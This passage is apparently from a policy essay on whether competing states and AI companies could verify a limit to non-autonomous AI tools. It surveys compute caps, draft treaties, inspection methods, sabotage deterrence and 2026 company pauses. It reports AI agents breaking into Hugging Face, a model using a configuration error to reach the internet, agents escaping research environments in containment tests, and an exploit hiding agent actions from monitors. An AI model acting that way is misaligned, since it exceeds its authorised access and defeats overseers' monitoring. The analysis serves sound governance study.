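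ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes September 2026 instructions on drone defence that require commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and one service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Some of this may save time without adding danger, since a second test of the same equipment for the same purpose may reveal little. But 10 days leaves less time for difficult legal questions. The hurry comes from the threat of enemy drones, which would remain even if every state gave up AGI.

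## Rules that would limit autonomy, and whether they can be verified

Racing competitors will restrict their AI to non-autonomous tools only if they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several sets of rules for advanced AI, but most restrict computing power or superintelligence and barely deal with autonomy. This is partly because inspectors can count computer chips but have no reliable way to check from outside whether a person approves what an AI system does.

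### What the main proposals forbid

Aguirre suggests two hard caps on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to build a model, which was more than any developer had used by March 2025, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would also have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in 2025, can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so an AI system could run on roughly 100,000 of them before reaching the cap.

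He intends the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but doubts they would prevent AGI unless governments set them very low. A useful agent can run on a tiny fraction of 100,000 chips. He therefore relies on liability and licensing to address autonomy.

A company that built or ran a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused, so a victim wouldn't have to show that the company was careless. Every company responsible for the system would be liable, and they would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A court could also order a company to stop dangerous work before any harm occurred.

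A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification. This rule accounts more fully than the others proposed for how easily a tool becomes an agent. Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy. A general model from 2026 trained on long tasks would probably fail the test, even if its maker sold it only as a chatbot, because a customer could put it in a scaffold.

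Licensing would depend on the same three properties. The developer of a system strong in all three would need a national regulator to approve its safety plan before training. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee limits on the risk and build in a kill switch that nobody could remove. Only systems above the caps would be banned outright, so a company could legally sell a general agent below them once it met these requirements.

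*A Narrow Path* is another comprehensive plan with similar aims. As Aguirre describes it, all development of the most advanced AI would go through a single international body, and the rules would be flat prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. This would leave no separate, legal national or company projects to race one another. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

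Mitchell and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, address autonomy most directly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people hand over, and argue that the risk to people rises with each level. The highest level is a system that can write and run new code by itself. They argue for what developers ought to do, but don't say who would stop a developer that disagreed. Many coding agents sold in 2026 write and run code, so an inspector applying this rule would have to examine what each agent's software allowed it to do.

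The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has wide support but specifies no threshold or enforcer. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

To put such a ban into practice, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012. Their main limits are:

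- No new training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than developers used for several leading models of 2025.
- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move into a declared facility within 120 days.

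The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. The United States and China would administer the treaty through a council in which each had a veto.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI. Its definition of restricted training methods leaves out techniques, such as prompting, that don't change a trained model, and it seems to leave out scaffolds too. States could then obey the treaty while running every agent they already had. The treaty would hold agents near their present abilities rather than limit AI to tools.

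| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What an inspector would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Models above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | National regulators, then an international agency | Computation reported by chips |
| Aguirre's liability and licences | General, capable, autonomous systems without safety guarantees | Courts and national regulators | Safety evidence and company records |
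| *A Narrow Path* | Advanced development outside one international body | International institutions | Advanced projects elsewhere |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agents | Left open | What the software may do unapproved |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until experts agree it is safe and the public supports it | Left open | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States, China and a technical body | Chips, training code and researchers |

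### Why autonomy is harder to check than computing power

Advanced AI chips are well suited to inspection. They are expensive, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Aguirre notes that one company, TSMC, makes the vast majority, using machines that only ASML knows how to build. A government can track the chips from the factory to the data centre and calculate how many operations they could perform.

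Autonomy leaves no comparable trace. When a programmer deletes the approval step from a scaffold, as in the village library, the same model keeps producing the same messages on the same chips, and a meter counting FLOP gives the same reading. The scaffold itself needs no AI chips, so it can run on an ordinary computer in another country and exchange text with a model in a data centre that inspectors visit every week.

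Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Computation is an even weaker proxy for autonomy, because a small model trained on long tasks may act for hours without help, while a much larger one may only answer questions.

The date of a rule also affects how much inspectors have to see. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training, and they expect controls on use to be more invasive. It is too late to set a tool limit before the systems it would restrict exist, since companies were selling general agents well before late 2026. Those companies also couldn't prove that they had deleted the models, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

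Writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to distinguish military from civilian uses would also expose algorithms, data and military weaknesses. They suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry visible marks, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, instead of trying to limit AI itself. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of rich markets.

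States could apply the same idea to autonomy by requiring agents to run on marked hardware and tools on unmarked hardware. That would help a regulator keep track of honest companies, but it would do little about a state that secretly ran agents on unmarked hardware.

### What each kind of evidence could reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, is the most detailed survey of inspection methods. It identifies six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which includes training a leading model but not running a few hundred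 agents.

#### Training runs

Large training runs are the easiest activity to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably locate those with about 10,000. But finding a run doesn't reveal whether the developer is training an agent or a better adviser. Only the code and data would show that.

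The draft treaty would require developers to hand over both for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and to use only techniques on an approved list. A tool limit could adopt the same procedure and exclude training on long real-world tasks from the list. Inspectors would then have to decide whether to allow training on long mathematics and programming problems, which makes a tool more useful but also gives it much of what an agent needs.

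A small hidden cluster could do some of the training. Under assumptions that Scher and colleagues call optimistic but realistic, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, which implies 73 days for 10²³ and two years for 10²⁴. But researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, an equally strict limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research.

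#### Reports from the chips and their surroundings

Some of the tools inspectors need could be built into the chips themselves, and Aguirre lists several possibilities. A chip's response time to a signal could show roughly where it is, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip could block connections to chips outside an approved list, or stop after a fixed number of operations unless a regulator renewed its licence. It could also produce cryptographic proof of the code and data that went into a model.

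These features could show which model was running and how much work it did, and a regulator could turn the model off by withholding a licence. Aguirre thinks existing chips contain enough security hardware for a first version. Baker and colleagues agree that on-chip features offer the most transparency, but they warn that technical problems remain unsolved and that one side may not trust the suppliers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A first version might therefore restrain companies long before a rival government could trust it.

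One advantage of network taps and power meters is that inspectors could attach some versions to chips already in use. A meter gives only an estimate, though, so an operator could hide small amounts of computing within its margin of error. If inspectors could measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 2%, the operator could conceal the work of 2,000 chips, enough to complete a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP run in about six days.

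Even with full access to the data on the chips, inspectors couldn't see whether a person had read a model's email before it was sent. The messages going into and out of the model would show only that it had asked to send the email.

#### Usage records

Approval records are the most direct evidence of whether a model acts autonomously. The software that runs the model can log each action the model proposed, who approved it and when. But developers can forge these logs, and a program can easily approve actions in a person's place.

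Inspectors could still catch careless forgeries by comparing the log with the payroll. Suppose a company records a million approved actions a day and employs 100 reviewers who each work eight hours. Each reviewer would have about 2.9 seconds per action, so either the reviewers read almost nothing or software is approving the actions. This check works against a company that wants to run agents on a large scale, but a government laboratory running a few dozen agents could easily hire enough reviewers to make its log look plausible.

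#### Visits and witnesses

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about verification because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips and check how they are connected. The draft treaty suggests placing declared facilities within 12 hours of an international airport and lets states demand inspections of suspicious sites. A visit reveals much less about autonomy, because the operator can switch on human approval before the inspectors arrive and switch it off after they leave. To prevent this, inspectors would have to stay permanently or keep control of the software.

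Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, and people inside a project know what its systems do. These methods work better when more people share the secret. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project of 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure and a project of five would have a 5% chance. These methods are therefore more likely to expose the training of a leading model, which takes a large staff, than the removal of the approval step from a scaffold, which one programmer can do.

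#### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A careful cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch a violation 90% of the time on three tasks and 20% on the fourth, their chance of catching that cheat is 20%. Using three independent methods on the fourth task, each with a 20% chance of success, would raise this to 49%.

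Under a tool limit, verification is likely to be weakest for small-scale use of a model that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might eventually detect such use, but that power meters, interviews and whistleblowers would not. This gap matters more for hacking and AI research, where a few very capable agents might be worth having, than for the economy, where a few hidden agents would add little to national output.

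### The stability condition

A mutual limit doesn't need perfect inspection. Each state needs enough warning to stop a cheat before the cheat gains anything important, so the limit holds if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the start of the secret project until the rival is sure of it. Response time is how long the rival then takes to consult allies, confront the cheating state, and cut off its chips or disable its project. Suppose detection takes four months and the response takes five. If breakout takes two years, the rival completes its response 15 months before the cheating state would have competitive agents. If breakout takes two months, the cheating state has those agents two months before the rival detects the project and seven months before the response is complete.

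Detection also involves luck. In a second example, inspectors visit at the end of each month and have a 30% chance of spotting the project each time. The response again takes five months, so they have to find the project at least five months before it finishes. The last column shows how large the penalty must be, compared with the prize for success, before cheating stops being worthwhile on average.

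| Breakout time | Inspections in time | Chance of catching the cheat in time | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 19 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 12 months | 7 | 92% | 0.09 |
| 6 months | 1 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 2 months | 0 | 0% | None is enough |

All these numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. As the breakout time gets shorter, the limit needs heavier penalties and eventually fails completely. A penalty after the breakout might still deter a cheater, provided its new agents didn't make it too strong to punish.

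States could instead try to inspect and respond faster. If breakout takes two months, weekly inspections and a response within two weeks would bring the chance of catching a cheater back to about 88%. Governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as proof and how each would respond, because two weeks leaves no time to negotiate.

Another option is to increase the time needed for a breakout, which Scher and colleagues define as an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene. They considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the use of existing AI, and rely on inspection and political will instead. Moving from tools to agents should take much less time than building superintelligence, particularly for a country that has kept old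 agents on a drive. The same inspectors could therefore provide enough warning to enforce a ban on superintelligence but too little to enforce a rule limiting AI to tools.

Verification is necessary only when the limit is mutual. A state that unilaterally restricts itself to non-autonomous tools has no agreement that rivals could break, but it needs to know how far ahead they are and how quickly it could catch up.

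### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that had already prepared its response could act within days. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter one another in this way, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

They reason that a state has cause to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. They therefore expect other states to disable any such project before it finishes, and they expect this threat to keep every state from starting one.

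The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first read a project's messages to learn where it was vulnerable. Saboteurs could then secretly corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often, which the victim might mistake for ordinary trouble with a training run. If that failed, hackers could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last. On this account, the victim couldn't protect itself at a reasonable price. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

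Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrence already exists by default and needs no lengthy treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, including hacking and autonomous operation, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. That objection is fair against an unverified promise but weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which has inspectors and allows states to disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort. The two plans also overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections too, so that states don't attack harmless data centres. They suggest that an AI system could examine code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, though they call the idea speculative.

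#### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, studies the same contest from the position of the state that expects an attack. Several of his points count against relying on MAIM. Saboteurs who expect to stay hidden are hard to deter with threats of retaliation, so states might attack more readily than the theory assumes. Yet an attack subtle enough to hide may do too little damage to stop the project, and a larger one could start a major war.

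Mueller also doubts that countries can easily make themselves vulnerable enough to reassure each other. A few nuclear warheads can destroy so much that neither superpower could escape the danger. But the American AI industry is large, spread across many sites and mostly private, and its owners have strong reasons to protect it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built in remote places, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then be more likely to escalate. A state worried about sabotage therefore has a motive to build data centres near civilians, even though a stable MAIM arrangement requires remote ones.

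MAIM isn't a tool limit. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes it, predicts that states will compete over AI-enabled weapons and calls for legal rules for AI agents rather than a ban on them. States could also use MAIM's threat of sabotage to enforce a tool limit, but this would be harder than using it to stop a bid for superintelligence, which needs an enormous data centre that a rival can target. A state that converts existing tools into agents can use the data centres that already serve its hospitals and offices, and a rival could stop the agents only by shutting down the tools as well.

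### National standards and treaties

Governments can adopt national standards without waiting for other countries. Domestic regulators can also police autonomy more easily than foreign inspectors, because they can demand a company's software and records, question its staff under oath and prosecute executives who lie. Aguirre would roughly follow this division, regulating superintelligence through hard limits that countries can check from outside, and general agents mostly through each country's liability law and licences.

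National rules could ease the commercial race within a country, but they would do much less about the race between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Governments can also exempt themselves. Courts may be able to make a private company pay for the harm its agent does, but they are unlikely to be able to inspect a secret military laboratory.

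Roussel and colleagues make the most careful case that self-interest could be enough for a moratorium on superintelligence, though even in their model a state joins a mutual pause far more readily than it pauses alone. They add in a footnote that self-interest may not be enough, because a lack of verification could still prevent a mutual pause. A treaty would help with a mutual pause by giving each state evidence that the other has stopped, but it can't do much for a state that would have to stop alone.

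Aguirre would have the American government act first, by asking companies not to exceed the training cap and telling other countries that it might lift the cap if they refused to do the same. Licensing would follow within about a year, and then negotiations with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. The United States would lose little by going first if the others refused, as long as it didn't wait long for their answer. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

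National law can restrict AI to non-autonomous tools, but it can't assure a foreign rival that the restriction is being followed. A treaty can provide that assurance about chips, though not about whether the AI running on them is autonomous. Two states could combine these approaches by inspecting each other's computing power and accepting each other's domestic regulation of agents, but each would still have to trust the other's government to follow its own rules.

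### Laws in force in December 2026

No major AI law in force in December 2026 appears to ban general agents as such. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI mainly by use and risk. It prohibits some practices, regulates high-risk systems and requires transparency from others. Aguirre criticises it for exempting military AI and for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

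The act comes closest to limiting autonomy in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them and intervene, which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each action. The duty doesn't apply yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

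An older European law already restricts one form of autonomy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank that lets software refuse loans by itself may fall under this rule, though there are exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that another law authorises. The rule protects people affected by such decisions and does not cover an agent that writes software or conducts research.

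In the United States, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. A new law would take time even with political support. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect. At that pace, a tool limit proposed in December 2026 would take effect in mid-2030.

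## How competitors have behaved when asked to hold back

No group of rivals has limited its AI to non-autonomous tools, so nobody knows from experience whether doing so would reduce racing. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and others stopped some of their training or withheld products, then asked for rules that would bind everyone. Nearly all of these measures slow AI development or add oversight but still let companies build agents.

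### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused in the summer, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models planned for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued while the large run was on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

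In September 2026 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI's response was the closest any company has come to restricting its models to non-autonomous tools. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and "tool use" means a model's ability to operate other programs, which is nearly the opposite of tool AI. On a literal reading, OpenAI's staff could still consult their best models during the pause but not run them as agents.

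The pause was much narrower than a tool limit in other ways. Only OpenAI adopted it, and it lasted 11 days. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their agents throughout. OpenAI also went ahead with DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

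To end the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. A rule restricting AI to non-autonomous tools, without an exemption for such tests, would remove one way to check whether containment works.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

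In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This case bears on autonomy more directly than most because the problem was what the model did without permission. However, OpenAI withheld only this agent for poor behaviour and continued to sell others.

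#### What rivals did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models after OpenAI began its pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to a slowdown.

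Companies prepare releases months ahead, so none of this proves that anyone took advantage of OpenAI's pause. Rivals also had almost no time to follow its example. The pause became public around 25 September, about six days before it ended, and OpenAI didn't disclose that it had ended until 23 October. A rival that had also stopped training could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

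Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had on its own delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He implied that the delay showed the industry didn't need the joint slowdown that other companies wanted.

### Anthropic's pauses and its lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

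The policy is based on the idea that a company in the lead has room to be cautious, much like the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A mutual tool limit would narrow leads, so a company with this policy would have fewer occasions to pause.

Anthropic's conduct since then roughly fits the rule, at least by its own account. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June out of caution, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the remark.

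Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August the company paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which models learn to act. The pause affected only the most dangerous part of the training that makes agents competent.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) disclosed another delay. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and no incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than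 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up almost half of a typical lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Amodei acknowledged that this would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, which may slow it for longer than the delay does. It may extend the delay in January.

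Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

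That concession matters to anyone who wants rivals to trust one another, because securities law gave outsiders a reason to believe one company's claim without inspectors or chip meters. But the law covers only companies that sell shares to the public, and investors learned of the delay only because it might cost them money.

### Other reasons to pause

The pauses are weaker evidence for a tool limit because companies had plenty of reasons to pause other than calming the race. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. In its summary *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and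 hand over documents. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability law could apply to AI.

A company that fears lawsuits will stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, regardless of what its rivals do. This restraint can spread to every company under the same courts and last as long as the legal threat does. But the threat would not reach a Chinese laboratory or a secret military one, and it gives companies no reason to forgo agents that behave well.

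Self-interest also explains some of the security work. Pausing to protect a model's weights can help a company stay ahead, because the weights are its most valuable property and a thief could give a rival the company's whole lead at once.

Staff also pressed for caution. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning about the danger to humanity. Before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a later Axios article, adds that Amodei confirmed some of this reporting.

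Amodei thinks competition for staff can spread good practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but not the broader strategy. To set an example at the frontier, Anthropic has to stay near it, which encourages others to race as well. The mechanism also suits practices that require little more than money or attention, whereas a company that gave up agents to attract recruits might lose the revenue it needs to pay them.

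Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay became news. But the company was joining the MSCI stock indexes that day, which obliged index funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop without a comfortable lead. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, OpenAI had no such lead in September. It still stopped for 11 days, after a failure it could hardly ignore. A lead may matter more for long delays, but the only examples are two at Anthropic, which are too few to show whether it does.

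### Calls to slow down together

Employees asked for a collective remedy to competitive pressure before their employers did. In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

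On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators without waiting for others. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

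Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to carrying out the agreement. They noted that any of the leading companies could in theory have slowed its own work at any time, but that the proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026.

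Companies matched one another's statements within hours and matched a promise about evaluators the same day, but no case from 2026 clearly shows one company slowing its training because another had. Evaluators may still help make that happen, because they could tell a rival whether a pause was real. Nobody could do this for OpenAI in September or for Anthropic in November.

#### The White House accord

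On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models in training and in use, partly to stop them from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the team, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results.

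Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that it contained a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the issue.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Two months after the signing, the accord had therefore produced a timetable more than a change in behaviour. Its controls are designed for companies that run agents and want to keep them within limits, so even full compliance would not restrict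 autonomy.

#### Speed limits and a ceiling on intelligence

In his second essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to proposed laws. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let officials block training or release when a model falls short of the safety standards for its abilities. Under another of his five principles, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

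The wait would matter more as AI did more of the development work. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop a new generation and can start only when the wait for the previous one is over. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. If automation cut the 120 days to 20, the same waits would lengthen the cycle by 70% and 450%. In practice a company would keep working with older models during the wait, so the delays would be shorter.

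This proposal comes closest to a limit on autonomy, since it is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without people. It would restrict one use of new agents for a few months. Agents could still write software, run businesses and do research with models whose waiting period had ended.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argued, much as Aguirre does in *Control Inversion*, that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposal would cap intelligence but not autonomy, which are two of Aguirre's three properties.

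By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of this. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb fixed costs that would put makers of small custom models out of business. A leading company may therefore also ask for restraint because a rule that hampers smaller competitors can be worth having even if it slows the leader too. Ya Libnan includes a reply from safety advocates, who have long warned that people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

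Others think Amodei asked for too little. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so if only the United States slowed down, China would catch up before the risk was that small. The group wants the United States to pause immediately to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

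The two sides disagree more about how long developers must slow down to make AI safe than about whether rivals are willing to cooperate. A leading country can slow down for a year on its own without falling behind, but no lead is long enough for a ten-year slowdown, which would require a mutual limit.

### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have gone further than many people expected, though mostly toward exchanging information. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before their next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days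 before that meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

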